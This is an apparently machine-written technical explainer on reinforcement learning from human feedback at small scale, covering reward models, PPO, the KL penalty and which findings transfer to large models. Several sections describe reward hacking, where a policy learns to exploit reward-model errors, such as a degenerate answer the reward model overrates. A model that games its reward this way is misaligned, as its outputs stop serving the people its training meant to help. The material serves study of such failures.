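# Reinforcement learning from human feedback at small scale: how reward model, policy and PPO work together, and which results carry over to large models

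## The training method and what a small-scale version of it contains

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices and so can score any answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher. The method became widely known through OpenAI's ChatGPT, but the whole procedure also runs on a single machine, with models of a hundred million to a few billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Much of the public knowledge about RLHF comes from runs of that size.

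### A language model as a policy

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the next one. Drawing a token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the step produces an answer. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its $T$ tokens:

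$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If an answer has two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.2, the answer has a probability of 0.1.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning from rewards, a "policy" is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. A language model already fits this definition, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) set the problem up this way, and the language model being trained has been called the policy ever since.

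### Three stages

Training starts from a model that has learned to predict the next token in a large body of text. It continues the text it is given and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model that is given a question about the capital of France and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

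Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with this by training the model on prompts paired with good answers. The model again learns by predicting the next token, but only the answer's tokens count towards the error. The resulting model answers in the right format and at a passable standard.

The next stage produces the reward model. The fine-tuned model generates several answers to each prompt, and people choose among them. The reward model starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, with the output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. It then learns to give chosen answers higher numbers than rejected ones.

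The last stage, reinforcement learning, needs only prompts and no further human labels. The policy generates an answer and the reward model scores it. The proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm then raises the probability of tokens that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of the others, keeping each change to the policy small. The cycle repeats with new answers from the updated policy.

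Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave the three stages their current textbook form in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their InstructGPT models used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. About 40 contractors supplied the example answers and rankings. These datasets are tiny compared with those used for pretraining, which is one reason people with little hardware can use the method.

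### Four networks

The reinforcement learning stage uses four networks at once.

| Network | Receives | Returns | During this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The prompt and the answer so far | A probability for every possible next token | Changes |
| Reference policy | The same text | The probabilities that the starting model gives | Stays frozen |
| Reward model | The prompt and the complete answer | One score for the whole answer | Stays frozen |
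| Value model | The prompt and the answer so far | A prediction of the reward still to come | Changes |

The reward model and the value model are easy to confuse because both take in text and output numbers. The reward model scores a finished answer. Its network computes a number at every token, but the training code keeps only the last. In Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reconstruction of OpenAI's 2019 code, a 64-token prompt and a 24-token continuation yield 88 numbers, one of which becomes the reward. The discarded numbers mean little. For one summary in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), they are negative at nearly every token before the end-of-text marker, where the score is 0.65.

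The value model predicts the eventual reward at every token of an answer. PPO uses the difference between the prediction and the outcome to determine which tokens to credit.

Implementations differ in whether the four models are separate networks. In the 2019 code, the value model is a small extra output on the policy's network, so there are only three networks. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used a separate value network, initialized from the reward model, because updates to a shared network could damage the policy early in training. A separate network uses more memory. At two bytes per parameter, four networks of one billion parameters each take about 8 gigabytes, not counting the extra memory needed to train the policy and value model. Huang and colleagues used a machine with eight H100 GPUs, but for their largest policy, at 6.9 billion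 parameters, they still had to move the reference policy and the reward model off the GPUs.

### KL divergence

The reference policy is there to measure how far training has moved the policy. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For one answer, take the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy, and then the natural logarithm of that ratio. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over the answers that the policy itself generates:

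$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Its unit is the nat. It is zero when the two policies agree on every answer and positive otherwise.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and training has moved the policy to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference policy is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.529 − 0.161, or 0.368 nats. A policy that always answers A has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because it depends on the order of the two policies. Swapping them in the first case, which averages over the reference policy's answers instead, gives 0.511 nats.

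Divergence also adds up over the tokens of an answer. If 24 tokens were independent choices like the one above, the total would be about 8.8 nats. This is close to the 8 nats at which Ziegler and colleagues held one of their small models for 24-token continuations.

The training objective subtracts this quantity from the score, with a weight β:

$$\text{average score} \;-\; \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

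The subtraction is needed because the reward model learned from answers similar to the starting model's, and its scores become less trustworthy as the policy's answers move away from those.

### Where the method comes from

Learning a reward from people's comparisons is an older idea, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to make it work with deep networks on hard tasks. Contractors compared clips of one to two seconds from Atari games and simulated robots, and the agents learned the tasks with feedback on less than 1% of their interactions. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and added the KL penalty to the reward. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the style of a continuation, but 60,000 comparisons of summaries produced a model that mostly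 copied sentences from the article. Stiennon and colleagues supervised their labellers much more closely and collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only with supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues then extended the method from a single task to the full range of requests from OpenAI's customers, and their labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

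### Four kinds of small setting

The experiments of 2019 and 2020, though large for their time, now count as small. Two of them are now standard exercises. Most of what people mean by small-scale RLHF consists of these two exercises, examples solved by hand, and experiments with a simulated judge. Each leaves out different parts of the full method.

The earlier example of one prompt with answers A and B can be solved by hand if A scores 1, B scores 0 and β is 0.5. The starting policy has an average score of 0.5 and no penalty, so its objective is 0.5. A policy that chooses A with probability 0.9 gets 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.368 = 0.716. One that always chooses A gets 1 − 0.5 × 0.693 = 0.653, which is worse. This example has no neural networks. The task is a single prompt, each answer is one symbol, the judge is a pair of given numbers and the policy is a list of two probabilities. With no sampling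 noise or failure to learn, any effect must come from the objective itself.

**GPT-2 steered towards positive sentiment.** Ziegler and colleagues gave the policy an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a book and had it write 24 more. For the controlled version of the task, they replaced the human with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, which returns the log odds that a text is positive. The released code uses a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. This setup is simpler than RLHF in practice because the task is one trait of style, the answer is about a sentence long, and the classifier is a small network whose scores are always consistent. Many versions also drop the reward model and use the classifier's output directly as the reward. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, a reward model trained on 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices worked nearly as well as using the classifier directly. The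 classifier scores only sentiment, so the KL penalty alone has to keep the text coherent, which makes it part of the task's definition as well as a safeguard.

**Summaries of Reddit posts.** The data come from Stiennon and colleagues, who kept 123,169 posts whose authors had added a summary of 24 to 48 tokens. Huang and colleagues repeated the work with Pythia, an openly released family of models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They chose the task because summaries are short and their faults are easy to name, such as factual errors, important omissions and invented details. The reward model is still trained on real human comparisons, but the setting covers only one task and often simplifies the final evaluation. Huang and colleagues used the language model GPT-3.5 for that step instead of people. Human judgement on this task is also noisy, and Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers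 agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons.

**A large reward model in place of the human.** In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. Smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels, and a policy of usually 1.2 billion parameters trained against them. The tasks are as varied as InstructGPT's because the prompts cover the same broad range of instructions. Replacing the human with a model simplifies the problem, since the gold model's labels are perfectly consistent and it is built much like the models that imitate it. But it also lets the experimenters measure the gold score at every point of training, which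 would be far too expensive with human judges.

### What would have to be true for a result to carry over

An experiment in one of these settings might show that a certain β works well, or that quality starts to fall after a certain divergence. Four premises would have to be true for such a finding to hold in a model hundreds of times larger, and people who cite small runs seldom state them.

Small and large models can be trained on the same objective, but other parts of the procedure vary. In *OR Else*, Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the objective that underlies the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, score minus β times KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues made the policy, reward model and value model equal in size, whereas Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their largest policy, partly because training a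 larger one could be unstable. Leading developers have also moved on from the three-stage recipe. Lambert describes training in 2026 as many rounds that mix human preferences with automatically checkable rewards, sometimes followed by merging several specialised models into one, and he notes that work on reasoning often omits the KL penalty. According to *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026), RLHF with PPO is well developed between 1.3 and 175 billion parameters but has had little study between 70 and 500 million, the range that includes the GPT-2 exercise.

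Success is measured differently in each setting. It is a classifier's log odds in the sentiment task, a win rate against human-written summaries in the Reddit task, and a gold score in the simulated task. For a deployed assistant, it should mean that people are better served. Rane and colleagues report scores from the reward model that the policy was optimised against, and do not present them as evidence of human preference. A finding about one of these measures applies to another only if the two rise and fall together.

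Extrapolating from small models to large ones assumes that the trend with size is smooth. Results from three model sizes will mislead if the curve bends just beyond the third. Even where a regular trend exists, small models can hide it. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for such a trend in pretraining, using models from 4 million parameters up. They could not fit a reliable scaling law with 16 combinations of training settings per size, and needed 256 to fit an accurate one, because small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones. They did not study RLHF, which has more settings to get wrong.

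Applying small-scale results to a large model assumes that no new behaviour appears as the model grows. A measured quantity can follow a smooth curve while the larger model starts doing something the measurement doesn't cover. *Signal and Noise* (2025) points to benchmarks on which models score no better than chance until they are trained with a lot of compute. Ways of fooling a reward model could emerge in the same way. If a reward model overrates false but persuasive arguments, a policy too weak to write them can't exploit the error, so the small run won't reveal it.

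Findings differ in how many of these premises they depend on. In the example with two answers, always answering A is worse than answering A nine times in ten. This follows from the objective, so it holds at any model size as long as the procedure is the same. A claim that a policy can move 10 nats from its starting point before quality drops depends on all four premises.

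## The reward model

The reward model turns labellers' choices between answers into a score for each answer. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for ranking items from paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x, y)$, and that its chance of winning a comparison is proportional to $e^{r(x, y)}$. The chances of the two answers must add up to one, so the probability that the first beats the second is

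$$p = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, which equals the natural logarithm of the odds.

Training looks for the scores that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The probability of all the choices together is a product, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per comparison. Reversing the sign, so that lower is better, gives the loss for one comparison:

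$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the difference is 0.8. The predicted probability of the labeller's choice is then 1/(1 + e^−0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the labeller had picked the other answer with the same scores, the probability would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17.

The slope of the loss determines how strongly each pair changes the model. In the example, training pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down with a strength of 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. If the label were reversed, the strength would be 0.69. For a correctly ordered pair with scores 4 points apart, it is only 0.02. Most of the learning therefore comes from pairs that the model scores in the wrong order or close together.

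Disagreement between labellers limits the gap between two answers' scores. If three in four labellers prefer answer A to answer B, the loss is lowest when A's score is ln 3 (about 1.10) higher than B's. If all of them prefer A, a larger gap always lowers the loss, so the gap keeps growing for as long as training continues.

Giving each answer a single score also restricts which preferences the model can represent. If the model gives A odds of three to one over B, and B the same odds over C, it must give A odds of nine to one over C. Real labellers may not be so consistent. As a group, they could even prefer C to A, creating a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce.

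### Why raw scores cannot be compared

Adding 100 to both scores in the example gives 101.2 and 100.4. The difference is still 0.8, so the probability and the loss are unchanged, and no amount of comparison data can distinguish the two versions. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding a constant to all scores for a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, even if the constant differs between prompts. The policy that maximizes score minus KL penalty also stays the same, because every answer to a prompt gains the same amount.

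A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself. An answer that scores 3 is not necessarily better than one that scores 2 on another prompt or with another reward model. Huang and colleagues trained each of their reward models four times with different random seeds. At 2.8 billion parameters, the average score on held-out comparisons had a standard deviation of 2.4 across runs, more than the typical spread of scores within a single run (1.4). The accuracy of the four runs varied by only 0.3 percentage points.

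Multiplying the scores does change the predicted probability. Doubling 1.2 and 0.4 raises it from 0.69 to 0.83, so the comparisons determine the scale. The scale also matters in reinforcement learning, where doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.

Normalisation sets the zero point of the reward model's scores by convention. Huang and colleagues ran the trained reward model over the human-written summaries in the fine-tuning data, averaged the scores, and set a constant in the output layer to make that average zero. A positive score then means that a summary is better than a typical human-written one, by the reward model's estimate.

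In theory this step changes nothing, but some fixed numbers in the training code depend on it. For example, Huang and colleagues give a fixed score of −1 to any answer that never reaches the end-of-text marker. This is a penalty if ordinary answers score around zero, but it would reward the policy for never finishing if they scored around −5.

### Building one from a language model

A new output layer, the linear head, turns the fine-tuned model into a reward model. For each token, the network computes a list of numbers that summarises the text up to that point. The head multiplies each number by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant to get the score. If the list has 2,048 numbers, the head adds 2,049 parameters to a network with a billion. These new parameters start at small random values, so the first scores are arbitrary, but the rest of the network can already process the text.

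The score comes from the end-of-text marker because this kind of language model processes text from left to right, and only the last position has access to the whole answer. The loss applies only there, so the outputs at earlier tokens mean little. To find the marker, the code locates the first padding token (filler that brings all texts in a batch to the same length) and steps back by one. Huang and colleagues advise against the common practice of using the same token for padding and the end marker, because fine-tuning then ignores both and the model often fails to learn to stop.

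Each training step runs the chosen and the rejected answer through the same network and subtracts one score from the other. Huang and colleagues made one pass through the 92,858 comparisons in the training part of the public Reddit data, in batches of 64, which comes to about 1,450 updates. A single pass is usual because reward models overfit easily, memorising particular comparisons instead of learning what makes an answer good. But Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that eight of their eighteen best reward models had gone through the data twice.

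The data also contain cues that have little to do with quality, such as length. In the Reddit comparisons, the median chosen summary is 32 tokens long and the median rejected summary is 30, so a reward model can lower its loss slightly by favouring longer summaries.

### What small reward models get right

Accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model gives the labeller's choice the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. The 2024 results of Huang and colleagues, averaged over four runs per size, show how far 92,858 comparisons took models of that generation:

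| | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All held-out Reddit comparisons | 62.8% | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| Labelling batch 11 | 50.8% | 60.3% | 65.3% |
| Labelling batch 13 | 77.1% | 70.8% | 74.5% |
| News articles, absent from training | 62.7% | 66.5% | 68.6% |
| Agreement with GPT-3.5 | about 40% | 72.6% | 76.7% |

These figures are better than they look because even researchers agree on only 73% of such comparisons, which puts a perfect score out of reach. The held-out comparisons are also more varied than the training data. They include 241 different pairings of the models that wrote the summaries, while the training data has 47. The reward models did almost equally well on news articles, which suggests that they learned something about summaries in general.

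However, the results behind this average varied widely between batches. In batch 11 the 1B model did no better than chance, and in batch 13 it beat both larger models. An experimenter who tested on only one of these batches would draw the wrong conclusion about the model, and perhaps about the effect of size.

Accuracy also varies with the labellers' confidence, recorded on a scale from 1 to 9. The 6.9B model reached 79.5% at 1 and 76.5% at 9, but only 58–59% at 4 and 6. Huang and colleagues take 1 to mean very low confidence and have no explanation for the high accuracy at that rating. The pattern would make sense if the scale ran from certainty about one summary to certainty about the other, with doubtful cases in the middle. If so, even the largest model does little better than chance when people find the choice hard.

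Calibration is a stricter test than accuracy. If the scores mean what the Bradley–Terry formula implies, pairs of answers whose scores differ by 0.8 should be in the right order 69% of the time, and pairs that differ by 2 should be in the right order 88% of the time. In Huang and colleagues' models, accuracy rose with the score difference but did not follow the predicted curve, and they call the models under-calibrated. This matters for PPO, which uses the size of the differences, but not for best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If pairs that differ by 2 were in the right order only 70% of the time, the true log odds would be 0.85 instead of 2. Inflating all scores by that ratio would weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward by more than half.

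The table shows that the 1B reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 in only 40% of cases, although it matched the human labellers in 63%. A reward model that made only random mistakes would agree with GPT-3.5 at least half the time, so something that raised this model's scores must have been correlated with what GPT-3.5 marked down.

This is a serious problem for a small experiment, because the same outside judge often grades the final policy. If the 1B reward model had to choose between the two answers in each of these comparisons, it would choose the one GPT-3.5 rates lower about six times in ten. PPO would then push the policy towards such answers for thousands of steps. The judge would rate the policy lower, and the experimenter might blame excessive training when the reward model and the judge had disagreed from the start. GPT-3.5 did rate two of Huang and colleagues' 1B policies very poorly,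 though they had also moved unusually far from their starting point.

Neither the reward model nor GPT-3.5 is a ground truth for answer quality, but an experimenter can measure how often they agree on a few hundred of the starting policy's answers before any reinforcement learning. If agreement is near or below 50%, the experimenter can't tell from the final grade whether the training worked. Using the same judge to label the comparisons and grade the policy, as in the experiments with a gold reward model, removes most of the mismatch.

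Small reward models have improved a lot since then, largely because of better data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 26 million curated comparisons. One of the 8-billion-parameter models topped Malik and colleagues' ranking with 84.1 points, ahead of reward models and general-purpose judges many times its size. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 74.7, while guessing would score about 25.

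*Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) tested even smaller models. Its 400-million-parameter specialists scored 91.2% on reasoning, matching a 70-billion-parameter reward model, but only 78.8% on open conversation, compared with the large model's 89.7%. The comparison favors the small models because they were given both answers at once, while the large model scored each separately. A reward model that compares pairs also can't score an answer during PPO without a second one to compare it with.

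Many teams no longer train a reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model unchanged and subtracts a length penalty from its score.

### Whether accuracy predicts a good policy

People who use an existing reward model usually choose it by its accuracy on a benchmark. The best-known benchmark is RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is labeled. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies after training.

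Malik and colleagues built a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, most of which offer one correct answer and three wrong ones. To test whether its scores predict results in best-of-n sampling, they had an 8-billion-parameter policy write 16 answers to each prompt and had each of 113 reward models choose among them. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose.

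The link was much weaker with PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy against 17 reward models and averaged its scores on nine tasks. The starting policy scored 54.1. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised it to about 60, so above a modest level, extra accuracy made almost no difference. Some of the highest-scoring reward models, which had started from a different model than the policy or learned from different prompts than those used in PPO, barely helped. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint of each run, so their results don't show which policies would have got worse with further training.

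Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also requires them to be far enough apart. Suppose answers A and B to the earlier prompt each have a probability of 0.5. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, the average score rises at a rate of 0.25 as the policy starts to shift towards A. If A scores 0.51 and B scores 0.50, the order is the same, but the rate is 0.0025.

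Multiplying all the scores by 100 would fix this example, but it would not help if the reward model spread its scores widely in general and gave nearly equal scores to the answers this policy tends to write. The relevant quantity is the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. A variance a thousand times smaller makes that minimum time ten times longer, however accurate the reward model is. Because the variance depends on the policy, a reward model can work well for one policy and fail with another.

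The experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, and a strong reward model's scores were treated as the true reward. Five reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers by other models. A sixth ranked answers in the same order as the true reward but gave them scores that were closer together. After one pass through the prompts, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for reward variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 for a combination of the two.

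The negative figure is partly a product of the design, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge, because they built the squeezed model to be accurate and slow. The correlations also come from only a few reward models, and the training algorithm was RLOO, which is related to PPO but is simpler and has no value model. The PPO code of Huang and colleagues rescales its learning signal within each batch, which would offset scores that are uniformly too close together.

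The reward model's accuracy matters more as training goes on. In longer runs with the imperfect reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall, and policies trained with more accurate reward models generally reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence. Reinforcement learning depends on how accurately the reward model judges the policy's own answers, but benchmarks measure its accuracy on other models' answers. The reward model trained only on other models' answers judged 76.2% of such pairs correctly but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy, and reward models with a similar gap trained policies poorly.

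*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) shows that some reward model errors help train the policy. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.30 and 0.69 (for all the others combined). The average reward is then −0.44. In the paper's simplified setting, the push on an answer is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The push is 0.014 for the best answer and 0.37 for the mediocre one, so the policy settles on the mediocre answer and may stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, only the best answer gets a positive push.

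By the same reasoning, an error in the reward model does little harm if the misjudged answer still scores below the policy's average, or if the policy almost never writes that answer. But a long training run can still find a rare answer that the reward model overrates, because in the proof, the probability below which an answer can be safely ignored shrinks exponentially with training time.

Shang and colleagues used these ideas to revise the accuracy measure so that it doesn't penalize errors on answers scoring below the policy's average. They tested it with 13 reward models and four policies of one to three billion parameters. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three of the reward models did about equally well in best-of-n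 sampling, but under PPO two of them soon led a one-billion-parameter policy to exploit their errors. For now, a short trial run with the actual policy is a better guide than any benchmark.

### Reward models that write before they score

A generative reward model keeps the language model's ordinary output layer. It writes an assessment, and the score comes from that text. In the simplest version, a general-purpose language model acts as the judge with no further training.

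In one design, the model writes a comparison of two answers and ends with a verdict, "A" or "B". *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes using the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the verdict token as a numerical score. In another design, the model writes a critique of a single answer, followed by a score. Because the model samples its text at random, the same answer can score 3 on one attempt and 1 on the next. *IRPM* (2026) adapts the Bradley–Terry formula by averaging the predicted probability over such samples. If the rejected answer always scores 1, the chosen answer wins with a probability of 0.88 when it scores 3 and 0.50 when it scores 1, for an average of 0.69.

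A reward model that writes out its reasoning is slower, since each score may need hundreds of generated tokens instead of a single pass through the network. But the model can work through an answer before judging it, and people can read its reasons.

A generative reward model can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. Each was then used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. On one benchmark, RRM-32B gave a faulty justification for 59% of its correct verdicts, such as praising bullet points when the real difference between the responses was empathy. Qwen3-14B did so for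 40%.

Lai and colleagues conclude that policies learn to exploit the superficial features behind such verdicts. That is plausible, but this comparison involves only two reward models, which also differ in size and training. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote most of the reference justifications and judged whether the other justifications matched them.

A written judgement seems more reliable when the reward model has something to check the answer against. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had a generative reward model compare each of the policy's answers with a reference, on a scale where 0.5 meant equally good. For reasoning tasks the reference was a known solution. For other tasks it was the best of several answers from the fine-tuned model, chosen by a Bradley–Terry reward model. The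 policy scored above 0.5 on about 90% of newly collected prompts, but when the researchers read the high-scoring answers, many were worse than the reference. Programs that test an answer directly, for instance by running code, were the hardest for the policy to exploit, followed by the generative model with known solutions and then the generative model with references chosen by another reward model.

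## The KL penalty and the policy it aims at

For each value of β, exactly one policy maximizes the training objective, and a short formula gives it. The formula shows, before training starts, which policy a run is heading toward.

### The exact optimum

Written out in full for a single prompt $x$, the average score minus β times the KL divergence is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

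Both sums weight each answer by its probability under the policy, so they combine into one. Writing the score $r$ as $\beta \ln e^{r/\beta}$ gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}$$

This would be −β times a KL divergence if the denominators added up to one. They add up to some other number, $Z(x)$, and dividing by it turns them into probabilities:

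$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

The objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The policy affects only the last term, which is zero when the policy is $\pi^*$ and negative otherwise. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, and the highest possible value is $\beta \ln Z(x)$. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives essentially this proof. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) traces the result to work in control theory from 2005 and 2007, and notes that several fields later rediscovered it.

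The earlier example had two equally likely answers, with scores of 1 and 0, and a β of 0.5. For these values, the formula gives answer A a probability of $e^2/(e^2 + 1)$, or 0.88. The objective is then 0.717, slightly higher than the 0.716 for a policy that chooses A 90% of the time.

The last equation also gives the gap between a policy's objective and the maximum, which is β times the policy's KL divergence from $\pi^*$, as *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) notes. Dymetman shows that among all policies with the same average score as $\pi^*$, $\pi^*$ has the lowest KL divergence from the reference policy.

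### Four answers, one of them misjudged

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers. The reward model judges A, B and C correctly, but D is a rare degenerate text that it rates far too highly. The proxy reward is the reward model's score, and the gold reward stands for true quality. With β = 1, the calculation runs as follows:

| Answer | Reference probability | Proxy reward | Gold reward | e^(proxy/β) | Product | Optimal probability |
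|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.153 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.815 | 0.250 |
| C | 0.19 | 2 | 2 | 7.39 | 1.404 | 0.430 |
| D | 0.01 | 4 | −3 | 54.60 | 0.546 | 0.167 |

The products of the reference probabilities and the exponentials add up to Z = 3.265, and dividing each product by Z gives the last column. The average proxy reward is 0.250 × 1 + 0.430 × 2 + 0.167 × 4 = 1.78, and the average gold reward is 0.250 × 1 + 0.430 × 2 − 0.167 × 3 = 0.61. The objective equals β ln Z, or 1.18, so the KL divergence is 1.78 − 1.18 = 0.60 nats.

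Repeating this for other values of β gives:

| | A | B | C | D | Proxy mean | Gold mean | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.190 | 0.010 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 0.315 | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.047 | 1.15 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| β = 1 | 0.153 | 0.250 | 0.430 | 0.167 | 1.78 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.052 | 0.242 | 0.695 | 3.31 | −1.55 | 2.87 |

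A strong penalty lets the policy improve. At β = 2, most of the probability that leaves A goes to C, and the gold mean rises. As the penalty weakens, the gold mean peaks at about 0.83 near β = 1.8, where the KL divergence is 0.15 nats. By β = 1 the gold mean has fallen below its starting value, although the proxy mean has more than doubled. At β = 0.5 the policy produces the degenerate text about 70% of the time.

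D takes over so quickly because the formula turns differences in score into ratios of probability. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) study these ratios, in which Z cancels, in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. The ratio of D's probability to C's is (0.01/0.19) × e^(2/β). The reference policy makes D 19 times less likely than C, but D's two extra points of proxy reward multiply its relative probability by 2.7 at β = 2, 7.4 at β = 1 and 54.6 at β = 0.5. D becomes more likely than C once β falls below 0.68.

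The calculation of the policy doesn't use the gold rewards. If D had a gold reward of 4, every probability and KL divergence in the table would stay the same, but the gold mean at β = 0.5 would be 3.31. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, regardless of whether the movement raises or lowers the gold reward.

The penalty is larger for answers that the reference policy rarely writes. A policy that always writes D has a divergence of ln(1/0.01), or 4.61 nats, while one that always writes A has a divergence of 0.69. The penalty therefore gives some protection if the reward model's worst errors are on rare texts, but little if they are on common ones. It also penalizes an excellent answer as much as a bad one that is equally rare. In practice, according to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping the run at a chosen divergence.

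### Why the direction of the divergence matters

The penalty uses the "reverse" KL divergence. Swapping the two policies gives the "forward" divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), the reverse penalty discourages text that is unlikely under the reference policy, while the forward penalty discourages giving too little probability to text that the reference policy supports.

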